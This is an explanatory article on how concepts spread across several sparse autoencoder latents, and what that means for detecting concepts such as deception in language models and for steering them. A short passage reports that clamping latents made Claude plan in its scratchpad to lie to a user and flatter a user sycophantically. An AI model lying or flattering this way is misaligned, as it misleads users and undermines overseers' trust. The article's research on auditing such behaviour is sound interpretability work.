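# Concepts spread over several sparse autoencoder latents, and what this means for auditing and steering

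## How sparse dictionaries are searched and steered one latent at a time

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a short list of active units, called latents. Researchers who work on language model safety search for a latent that responds to a concept they worry about, such as deception or racial bias. They also alter a latent while the model runs to change what the model writes. Both methods work best when one latent represents the whole concept. Often several latents share it, so a search can miss cases and altering one latent can leave part of the concept in place.

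### Activations and their reconstruction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a vector of activations, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers from which the following layers compute their own output. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypotheses that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that it fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. If both hold, a single number in the vector may not mean anything by itself, so interpreting the activations requires some way to recover the directions.

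An SAE does this in two steps. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. It compares $x$ with a set of weights $w_i$ for each latent and adds a bias, and the activation function ReLU turns every negative score into zero. The result $z_i$ is the latent's activation, a measure of how strongly it fires. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each latent's decoder direction $d_i$ by its activation and adds everything up. The sum $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and whatever it fails to capture, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error. The set of all directions $d_i$ is the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average over many tokens:

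$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\| .$$

The squared term penalises error. The other term, the sparsity penalty, increases the loss in proportion to the strength of each active latent, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the penalty and use a different activation function, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero.

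Suppose, for example, that the activation is $x = (1.3, 2.2, 0.7)$ and the decoder bias is zero. Latent A has the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and latent B the direction $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder gives A an activation of 2 and B an activation of 1, while every other latent scores below zero and stays off. The reconstruction is then $2 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8)$, and the error is $(0.1, 0, -0.1)$. Both directions have length 1, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.02 for the error plus 0.3 for sparsity.

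Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized 2024 model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. But nothing in the loss refers to human concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovery of a particular structure from the model must be tested separately.

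### Labels and the single-latent audit

People can't read through 34 million latents, so researchers have language models label them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, shows a model short texts in which brackets mark the tokens that activate a latent, and asks what they have in common. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe a common refinement that adds texts that activate the latent weakly or not at all, for contrast. Researchers then score the label by having a language model mark which new texts contain the concept and checking how well its marks match the latent's activations.

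Anyone can search such labels on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for inspecting models. Users can search over 50 million latents and other vectors, either by the wording of the label or by running a text through a model to see which ones activate. One entry, latent 794 in an early layer of GPT-2 small, has automatic labels from two different models: "words related to dishonesty and deceit" and "terms related to deceit and deception". Both labels describe vocabulary about deceit, but a model can deceive someone without using any of those words.

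A single-latent audit starts with such a search. The auditor enters a word such as "deception", picks a latent whose label fits, and reads the texts that activate it most strongly to check that they are about deceiving people rather than, say, card tricks. The auditor then sets a threshold $\tau$ and monitors the model for tokens where $z_i > \tau$. If there are none, the auditor concludes that the concept was absent. An auditor with labelled examples can use them to choose the latent, instead of relying on the latents' labels. Gao and colleagues did this for 61 yes-or-no questions, fitting a classifier to each latent alone and keeping the best one. Researchers call this a k-sparse probe with $k = 1$.

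Each step can go wrong even when a concept isn't divided among latents. A label can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" still scored highly. Thresholds are also a source of error because weak activations are less specific. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet fired strongly on the bridge and faintly on other San Francisco landmarks. Raising the threshold reduces such false alarms but also lowers recall, the share of true cases that the monitor catches. Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label based only on selected activating examples, such as the top texts, as weak evidence. They ask for predictions on unseen texts, including near misses chosen to expose a wrong label.

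An empty search is even weaker evidence that a concept is absent. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, invites readers of its explainer to search a map of 16,384 labelled latents to "see if a given feature is present". Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Searching the labels for one of the others would have wrongly suggested that the model had no concept of it.

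### Three ways to change a latent

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. With one latent there are three usual interventions:

| Intervention | New activation vector | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a decoder direction | $x' = x + \alpha d_i$ | The same push on every token, whatever the latent was doing |
| Clamping | $x' = x + (c - z_i)\, d_i$ | The latent's activation becomes $c$ on every token |
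| Ablation | $x' = x - z_i d_i$ | The latent's activation becomes zero |

Ablation is clamping with $c = 0$. In the small example, clamping B at 5 adds four times its direction and gives $(1.3, 4.6, 3.9)$, while ablating B gives $(1.3, 1.6, -0.1)$.

All three formulas keep the error because they start from the original $x$ rather than the reconstruction. Since $x = \hat{x} + e$, changing one latent's share of $\hat{x}$ leaves $e$ unchanged. Lamsiyah and colleagues write the general rule as $x' = x + D(z' - z)$, where $D$ holds the decoder directions and $z'$ the edited activations. A researcher who passed on only the edited reconstruction would also delete $e$, and could not tell the effect of the edit from the effect of the deletion. Deleting $e$ can make a model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, its predictions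 were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Templeton and colleagues clamped latents at every token and expressed the clamped value as a multiple of the latent's highest activation in the SAE's training data. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. At around a hundred times the maximum, models typically repeated one token. They found it odd that interesting effects usually required values outside the natural range, and guessed that this was because they were changing one latent that normally "might be co-active with several correlated features". If so, the exaggerated value made up for correlated features that stayed inactive, and successful steering does not establish that the latent carries the whole concept.

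### The safety-relevant latents of 2024

*Scaling Monosemanticity* did the most to popularize this approach. Templeton and colleagues reported latents for deception, bias, sycophancy, unsafe code and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet. They found many of them with targeted prompts, keeping latents that fired on every prompt about a topic and discarding those that also fired on unrelated prompts. Clamping a latent for sycophantic praise to five times its maximum activation made Claude gush over a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". Clamping one for awareness of gender bias in professions steered a sentence about a nurse towards female pronouns. Clamping a latent for secrecy to five times its maximum made Claude plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

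One case study resembled an audit. When asked to forget a word, Claude said it had, although its architecture does not allow this. The researchers noticed that a latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. Clamping it at twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and say that it could not forget it. Clamping a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer. Neither latent had a label about deception, although an appendix lists ten latents under deception and social manipulation, including latents for people who fool others, institutions that mislead the public, and biding time until the right moment.

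The researchers cautioned against reading much into the existence of these latents, since a model that has read many stories about liars will represent lying even if it does not lie itself. They wrote that their work did not show any of the latents to be useful for safety, and that the interesting question was when they activate. In later audits, some deception labels failed in use. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting and steering specified concepts in two large evaluations, after which a team at Google DeepMind lowered the priority of its SAE research. They defend SAEs as tools for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to specify. A search for deception starts with a specified concept, so it falls among the tasks where SAEs have the weaker record, although Peng and colleagues also note more favourable recent results on such tasks. The practice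 continues, and Neuronpedia now hosts dictionaries for models as recent as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

### How a concept comes to be spread

Feature splitting divides one broad concept into several latents that each cover part of it. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate in cases where a more specific latent already includes its direction, because training rewards using one active latent instead of two. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numbers, which may stop activating on dates and percentages once these have their own latents.

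Composition means that latents combine to express a meaning that none of them has alone. Templeton and colleagues imagine one latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state, which together would be enough to specify New York City.

The values of a multi-dimensional concept vary in a plane or a larger space, so no single direction can express them all. The standard example is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days arranged in order around a circle, with a cluster of latents covering it.

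Two or more latents are redundant when they have nearly the same direction and function. If two latents both fire on the word "Monday" and an auditor switches one off, the other still fires on it.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words that start with a lower-case "l" and another for words that start with the upper-case letter. They don't consider such a split necessarily a problem, because both halves are easy to find. Absorption is harder to notice. Their latent for "starts with S" fired on most such words but not on "short", and reading the texts that activated it would not have revealed the gap. Large dictionaries can also merge concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Where a small dictionary has three latents for colours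 and three for shapes, a large one may have nine, one for each pairing. "Blue" then has no latent of its own and is spread over the latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) has since reported little evidence that the arcs between the days on the weekday circle mean anything, and favours seven separate spokes over a continuous ring. The concept still does not fit on one line. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, find that SAEs often cover such curved arrangements in fragments, dividing some stretches more finely than necessary and covering others several times. How common plain duplicates are depends on the definition. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which studies dictionaries from a related method called sparse coding, removing near-duplicates cut 41% of the entries for an image-and-text model and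 29% for a small language model. Those dictionaries were trained without any term to discourage duplicates, and the similarity threshold was loose (a cosine of 0.6). A stricter threshold removed fewer entries.

### Missed detection and partial intervention

A missed detection occurs when the concept is present but the chosen latent does not fire. A latent's top-activating texts cannot reveal these misses, because the latent fires on all of them. To test for misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. In a dictionary of a million latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B, they examined 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.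 Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from real activating examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. Average sensitivity, the share of new texts that activate a latent, fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those of a million.

About 6% of the clearly interpretable latents missed at least half of the texts like their own examples, and most did well. The result is incomplete because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that need a long context, which removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries. They also measured each latent's recall on texts like its own examples, while an auditor cares about recall for the whole concept. A latent labeled "harmful requests" that responds only to requests for weapons could pass this test perfectly and still miss every request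 for help with fraud.

Partial intervention occurs when someone changes the chosen latent but leaves the rest of the concept as it was. In the small example, suppose that later layers read the concept along B's direction, $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Ablating B lowers the activation along that direction from 1.88 to only 0.88, because A is still firing and its direction overlaps with B's. An auditor who looks only at B sees a zero and concludes that the concept is gone, while nearly half of the signal still reaches the next layer. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that ablation can also make a latent look irrelevant when the model really uses it, because the model may have a second route to the same answer.

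## Theory and toy models of why one concept is divided among latents

A toy model is an artificial data set that researchers build from concepts they choose. They know each concept's direction and which examples contain it, so they can train an SAE on the data and check its latents against the known concepts. They can't do this with a real language model because nobody has the true list of its concepts. Experiments and proofs on toy models show that an SAE can divide a concept even when each concept has a single direction and the data contain no noise, because dividing it lowers the training loss.

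### The four-feature experiment

Chanin and colleagues built their data from four perpendicular unit vectors, which they call features, in a 50-dimensional space. Each data point is the sum of the features present in it. Feature 0 appears in 25% of the points, and features 1, 2 and 3 appear in 5% each. They trained an SAE with exactly four latents on 100 million points.

When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. Each latent fired on only one feature, and its decoder direction matched that feature. A single-latent audit of such a dictionary would make no errors.

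They then made one change, allowing feature 1 to appear only where feature 0 was present, just as the word "short" can appear only where a word starting with S appears. Feature 1's overall frequency stayed at 5%. The latents for features 2 and 3 remained perfect. Latent 0 kept the decoder direction of feature 0 but fired only when feature 0 appeared without feature 1. Latent 1 fired on feature 1, and its decoder direction became the sum of features 0 and 1.

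At these frequencies, a fifth of the points with feature 0 also contain feature 1, so latent 0 misses them. As with the latent for "starts with S", someone who looked only at the examples that activate latent 0 would not notice the missing cases.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

The proof that accompanies the experiment is short. Let $p$ be the direction of the general concept and $c$ that of the specific one, both of length 1 and at right angles. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

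| | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Specific latent | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

On a token that contains only $p$, the general latent fires at 1 and the specific latent stays off. On a token that contains both, the general latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the specific latent at 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c,$$

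which is exact for every value of $\delta$. The activations, however, add up to $2-\delta$. More absorption therefore means a smaller sparsity penalty at no cost in accuracy. This holds however rare the specific concept is, as long as it occurs at all. At $\delta = 1$ the general latent is silent whenever $c$ is present.

This version of the penalty exaggerates the reduction, from 2 to 1, because it counts only activations and lets the specific latent's direction grow longer than 1. The loss in the previous section multiplies each activation by the length of its direction. The penalty is then $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, but only from 2 to 1.41.

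The proof compares SAEs within one family, so it does not establish that training must end in full absorption. In further toy experiments, absorption was often only partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied slightly, latent 0 still fired on points with both features, but at 0.22 instead of 1, and it did not fire when feature 0 was a quarter weaker than usual. In another variant, where feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases, latent 0 fired at 0.67 on points with both. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would catch the points at 0.67 but miss those at 0.22.

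Absorption does not require a sparsity penalty either. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE, which instead limits how many latents can fire across a batch of inputs. If one latent represents what would otherwise take two, another latent can fire within the limit and improve the reconstruction.

### A worked example of detection and steering under absorption

Suppose that 100 tokens contain the general concept $p$, and that 30 of them also contain $c$. Absorption is complete, and the two latents have the unit-length directions $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. On 70 tokens the activation vector is $p$, and the $p$ latent fires at 1. On the other 30 the vector is $p + c$. The latent for the combination fires at 1.41 and reproduces this vector by itself, so the $p$ latent does not fire. An audit that uses only the $p$ latent to detect $p$ therefore has a recall of 70%.

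The table gives the amount of $p$ in the activation vector before and after each of the three usual interventions on the $p$ latent.

| | 70 tokens with $p$ only | 30 tokens with $p$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the $p$ latent | 1 | 0 |
| Amount of $p$, no intervention | 1 | 1 |
| After ablating the latent | 0 | 1 |
| After adding $4p$ | 5 | 5 |
| After clamping the latent at 5 | 5 | 6 |

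On the 30 tokens the latent is already at zero, so ablating it changes nothing and the concept passes to the next layer. Adding the direction works equally well on all 100 tokens. Clamping the latent to 5 adds the full 5 units of $p$ on the 30 tokens, where one unit is already present, so the total is 6 instead of 5.

A latent's success in steering is therefore poor evidence that it detects the concept reliably. A latent can have the correct decoder direction, and steer the model well when added, while its encoder misses 30% of cases. The activations' projection on $p$ is 1 on all 100 tokens, including those the latent misses, so a dense probe that had learned this direction would find every one of them. Ablating the combined latent has the opposite fault to ablating the $p$ latent. It removes both $c$ and $p$, so an attempt to delete only the specific concept also deletes the general one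 on those tokens.

### Which concepts keep a latent of their own

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises the loss, whatever data it describes. The answer includes a condition on every pair of latents. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the decoder directions of latents 1 and 2, and let $\bar z_2$ be the average activation of latent 2. For latents that are sometimes off, the condition amounts to

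$$\min_{z_1 = 0}\left(\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} - 1\right) \;\le\; -\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{z_1 = 0}\left(\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} - 1\right),$$

where the minimum and maximum run over tokens on which latent 1 is off.

Suppose latent 1 is "dog" and latent 2 is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so $z_2 = 0$ and the expression in brackets is always $-1$. The condition then forces $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot have both a latent for all dogs and a distinct latent for labradors. It can have one latent for each breed (feature splitting), or latents for some breeds and a "dog" latent that fires only on the rest (absorption). Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which the general latent has become the category "none of the above".

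The same condition determines which concepts one latent can represent. If latent 2 stands for something unrelated to dogs, it sometimes fires strongly when "dog" is off. The permitted range then covers every possible angle, so both latents are stable. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" are also stable, provided that no more than half of all tokens belong to any of them. On this theory, a concept is at risk of being divided when narrower concepts within it have their own latents. Deception seems to be one such concept, since it includes fraud, bluffing and false modesty.

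Dorrell checked the condition on a public SAE for GPT-2 small. None of the roughly 14 million pairs formed from about 3,700 sufficiently active latents broke it on the kind of web text the SAE was trained on. Some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent fired sparsely on French loan words in English text, but on French Wikipedia it fired widely, including whenever a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" fired. Two latents can therefore be separate on one kind of text and nested on another, which matters to an auditor who checks a latent on ordinary web pages and then uses it to monitor code.

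The theory fits the toy experiments less well when the nesting is imperfect. If feature 1 occurs without feature 0 even occasionally, the pair passes the test and could keep separate latents, yet Chanin and colleagues found partial absorption in this case. The two results are compatible because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and they apply to an ideal encoder that finds the best activations for every token, which a real SAE only approximates.

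A larger dictionary does not stop a concept from being divided among latents. Whenever a token activates two latents with different directions, a new latent aligned with the token's activation vector can reproduce that vector with less total activation. Dorrell shows that with unlimited latents, splitting continues until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent.

Training may also fail to reach the best dictionary. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a hierarchy of concepts creates absorption patterns that are partial minima. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss, so training can settle there. Their analysis uses an approximation for very rare concepts and a loss with no sparsity penalty. They also built an example with four known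 directions. Its reconstruction error was almost zero, but none of the learned directions matched a true one.

### Several latents that express a concept together

In absorption the chosen latent does not fire, whereas in composition it fires but carries only part of the concept. Suppose three latents with directions at right angles fire at 3, 2 and 1 whenever a concept is present. The concept's direction is then $(3,2,1)/\sqrt{14}$, and the projection of the activation vector onto it is $\sqrt{14}$, or about 3.74.

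An audit that watches the largest latent has no trouble here, since the latent fires every time. Ablation is another matter. With the largest latent at zero, the vector is $(0,2,1)$ and its projection on the concept's direction is

$$\frac{0\times 3 + 2\times 2 + 1\times 1}{\sqrt{14}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{14}} \approx 1.34 .$$

Ablating the largest latent leaves 5/14 of the original, or 36%, and ablating the two largest leaves 1/14, about 7%. Adding the largest latent's direction is also imprecise, because each unit added moves the vector 0.80 along the concept's direction and 0.60 at right angles to it, and the movement at right angles may change something else.

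### Covering a circle

Multi-dimensional concepts would be hard to fit into one latent under any loss. Suppose the values of such a concept lie on a circle and only one latent may fire for each point. A latent can scale its direction but not rotate it. If the reconstruction may be off by at most 10 degrees, each latent covers an arc of 20 degrees, 10 on either side of its direction. The circle then needs 360/20 = 18 latents, and an auditor who watches one of them sees an eighteenth of the concept.

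If two latents may fire at once, three directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point exactly. But halfway between two of the directions, both latents must fire at 1, for a total of 2, while a single latent aimed at that point would need only 1. Extra latents therefore still reduce the sparsity penalty, even though they aren't needed for exact reconstruction.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points on a circle. The larger SAEs divided the circle into finer arcs and had a slightly lower loss, and the loss could keep falling until the circle took up dozens of latents. This can leave fewer latents for other concepts. In one of their simulations, one common concept that could be divided this way took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents learned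 only 3 million distinct concepts. It missed rare concepts, which may well include dangerous ones.

When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the circle into arcs, and additional latents soon brought no benefit. This is probably because the encoder compares a projection with a fixed threshold. A long vector well to the side of a latent's direction can have the same projection as a short one right on it, so the latent cannot pick out a narrow arc. Michaud and colleagues call this perhaps their most important observation, since the activations of real models may vary in length in the same way. They leave open whether real SAEs waste latents like this.

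### The splitting theorem

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the covering argument to any number of dimensions. Let $d$ be the dimension of the space that the concept occupies, $t$ the length of its activation vectors, $\varepsilon$ the largest tolerated error and $k$ the number of latents that may fire together. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, the number of latents $N$ must satisfy

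$$N \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on the error. With one active latent the exponent is $d-1$, so the number grows exponentially with the dimension. Halving the tolerated error doubles the bound for a circle, where $d = 2$, and multiplies it by 32 for a concept with six dimensions. If two latents may fire together, the factor for six dimensions drops from 32 to 4. Once $k$ reaches $d$ the problem vanishes, and $d$ directions are enough. (The theorem allows negative activations, so that one direction serves two opposite arcs. The circle above would then need 9 latents instead of 18.)

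The bound applies only to a concept that fills a region of its space. It does not apply to days of the week if the model represents them as seven separate points, because seven latents can cover those points in any number of dimensions.

Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that adding a latent can lower the loss even when the existing latents can already express the concept. The loss in their analysis is half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. Suppose two latents point along the axes of a plane, the activation vector is $(1,1)$, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The loss is lowest when both latents fire at 0.9, because above that the penalty would rise by more than the error term would fall. This gives a loss of 0.19. A single latent along the diagonal would fire at 1.31 and reduce the loss to 0.136. The proof covers every direction between the axes. For a concept whose values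 spread evenly over a sphere and a penalty that is not too large, adding a latent along such a direction always lowers the average loss. Dalili and Mahdavi make no such claim for TopK SAEs.

Two researchers tested TopK SAEs on artificial data. Each input mixed four concepts from a set of 256, and each concept had between 1 and 16 dimensions. With 64 active latents per input, a concept with four dimensions used about 8 latents and one with sixteen used about 32. This is two latents per dimension, as expected if each axis needs one latent for its positive direction and another for its negative direction. With only 32 active latents, the concepts with sixteen dimensions were spread over 647 latents on average, and the reconstruction captured 47% of their variance, down from 93%. Concepts with twelve dimensions or fewer hardly changed. In response to these results, the researchers designed an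 SAE whose units are whole subspaces.

### The study of concept manifolds

In this literature, a manifold is a curved shape, such as a circle or a spiral, along which the values of a concept lie. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents fires on all values of the concept and together spans its space. In shattering, different latents fire on different stretches of the manifold and hardly overlap. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap, and no small group represents the whole shape. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse code can achieve capture if the reconstruction is accurate and the decoder directions are sufficiently distinct, so fragmentation is not inevitable even for a curved concept.

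To see when SAEs capture a shape, researchers generated data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on it. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could fire per input. The shapes shattered when fewer latents could fire and became diluted when more could.

Five types of SAE trained on Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, did not show compact capture. For concepts such as years, colours and temperature, the share of variance explained kept rising with the number of latents, well beyond the number of dimensions that the concept's shape occupied. Most of the SAEs represented years with some latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. The year 1987 therefore has no latent of its own in these SAEs, and someone searching for it has to combine latents for "ends in 7" and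 "the 1980s".

The curve also affects steering. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations step by step from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", and the model's predictions changed smoothly. Pushing along a single latent's direction moves activations off the curve. They offer this as an explanation for earlier reports that steering with one latent is often weak or erratic.

Their results also complicate the search for related latents. Latents that capture a concept fire together, but latents that shatter it fire together less often than chance, so a search for co-firing groups would miss them. The researchers therefore fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or apart, given the activity of all the others. In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, this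 method recovered the groups, but grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions did not. Without labels, it found groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. The researchers still consider such grouping unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one concept.

### What toy models cannot show

Toy models show that a mechanism exists, but the size of its effect depends on numbers the researchers choose. Latent 0 missed a fifth of its cases because feature 1 accompanied feature 0 a fifth of the time. The toy model doesn't show how often a real concept coincides with a narrower one that has its own latent, which Chanin and colleagues went on to measure in language models.

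Larger artificial data sets only partly narrow the gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates data from features that have correlations and hierarchies among them, with 16,384 features in the standard version. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it to check whether common quality scores for SAEs agree with their true quality, which can be computed only on synthetic data. But every feature in that data is a single direction by construction. An SAE that does well on it could still split a circle among several latents, and the results don't show whether a real model's concepts are directions, curves or something else.

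Toy models also have no later layers to process the activations and produce no text, so the arithmetic above applies only to the activation vector. Whether the 36% of a concept that remains after an ablation is enough to sustain a behaviour depends on how the later layers of a full network respond to it.

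## Experiments where the concept is known in advance

To count how many examples of a concept a latent misses, a researcher needs a list of all the examples, which neither the latent's label nor the texts that activate it can provide. In toy models, the researcher writes the list. *SynthSAEBench* scores each latent as a classifier for the artificial feature it matches best, and none of the five SAE designs in the study recovers the features perfectly. For real language models, researchers choose concepts simple enough that nobody disputes which texts contain them. One of the most detailed studies uses the first letter of a word, and another uses the properties of sentences generated from a grammar.

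### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues ran most of their tests on Gemma 2 2B, using tokens made up only of English letters, some with a leading space. Each prompt gave a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activation vector at the new word. They trained a dense probe, a linear classifier that reads the whole vector, on 80% of the tokens to predict the first letter, and kept the other 20% for testing.

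Spelling gives the correct answer. The probe shows whether the activation vector represents that answer, since otherwise no latent could detect the letter. The probe also gives a direction for each letter, and Chanin and colleagues chose the latent whose encoder weights had the highest cosine similarity with that direction as the letter's main latent. A k-sparse probe with $k = 1$ gave nearly identical results. For most letters, one or two latents stood out clearly, so an auditor would probably have chosen the same ones.

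The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No dictionary's latents matched the probe. In dictionaries where few latents fire per token, the main latents had high precision (most of their detections were correct) but low recall (they missed many cases). In dictionaries where many fire, the reverse was true. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was best at about 25 to 50 active latents per token in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best number also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best in the dictionaries with the fewest active latents. An auditor therefore can't assume that a dictionary with good average scores suits a particular concept.

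### Tracing an absorbed letter

When the main latent for a letter misses a token, another latent may have absorbed the letter, or the SAE may have failed to represent it at all. To find out which, Chanin and colleagues traced the letter S in the word "short". The main latent for S in an early layer has an F1 score of 0.81 but misses this word, and a latent for the word itself fires instead. That latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

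Ablating this latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other. When the part of its decoder direction along the probe's direction was removed first, ablating the latent had no significant effect. The model had been getting the first letter of "short" from this latent, which represents the whole word.

To measure how often this happens, they defined an absorption rate. They first allowed for ordinary feature splitting by adding latents to a k-sparse probe for as long as each new one raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L, which has separate latents for lower and upper case, the second latent raised the score by about 0.08. They then collected the tokens that the dense probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents activated. A token counted as absorbed if one latent had a clearly larger ablation effect than any other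 and that latent's direction overlapped with the dense probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the dense probe classified correctly.

"A is for Absorption" (2024) reported absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and some trained for the paper on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher rates, and the rates varied widely between letters. These figures are probably underestimates, because the method ignored cases in which the main latent fired weakly or several latents shared the absorbed direction. The method also did not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating a latent at the original word has little effect.

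Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by setting the main latent for the true letter to zero and giving the main latent for another letter its usual activation. On average, this worked best in layers 7 to 9, and better in smaller dictionaries than in larger ones. But results varied widely between words. The answer switched completely to the new letter for some words and did not change at all for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since the main latent for the true letter may already have been inactive on those words.

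### The revised absorption score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) revised the measure in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs. In individual cases, they saw that the main latent often fired weakly rather than not at all, and that several latents often shared the rest of the letter's direction. In some dictionaries, most cases of absorption showed at least one of these patterns. The new score therefore measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction $p$. It needs no ablation, so it works at every layer.

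Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents along $p$, and $A$ the total from all other latents that contribute positively. If $M$ is smaller than the amount of $p$ in the activation vector, the score for that token is

$$\frac{A}{A + M},$$

and otherwise it is zero. The final score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classified correctly.

Suppose the activation vector contains 10 units of the direction for S. The main latent contributes 4 and two others contribute 3 and 1. The revised score is then 4/8, or 0.5, whereas the 2024 method would have recorded no absorption because the main latent fired. The revised score measures how the letter's signal is divided among latents. It is not a rate of missed cases, since a monitor with a low threshold would also have caught this token. The score may also include some chance overlap, because the standard settings set no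 minimum contribution for the other latents.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with between 4,000 and 65,000 latents. Larger SAEs had more absorption in every design, although the increase was small for Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to represent general concepts first. The public Gemma Scope SAEs showed the same trend up to a million latents. Allowing more latents to fire reduced absorption.

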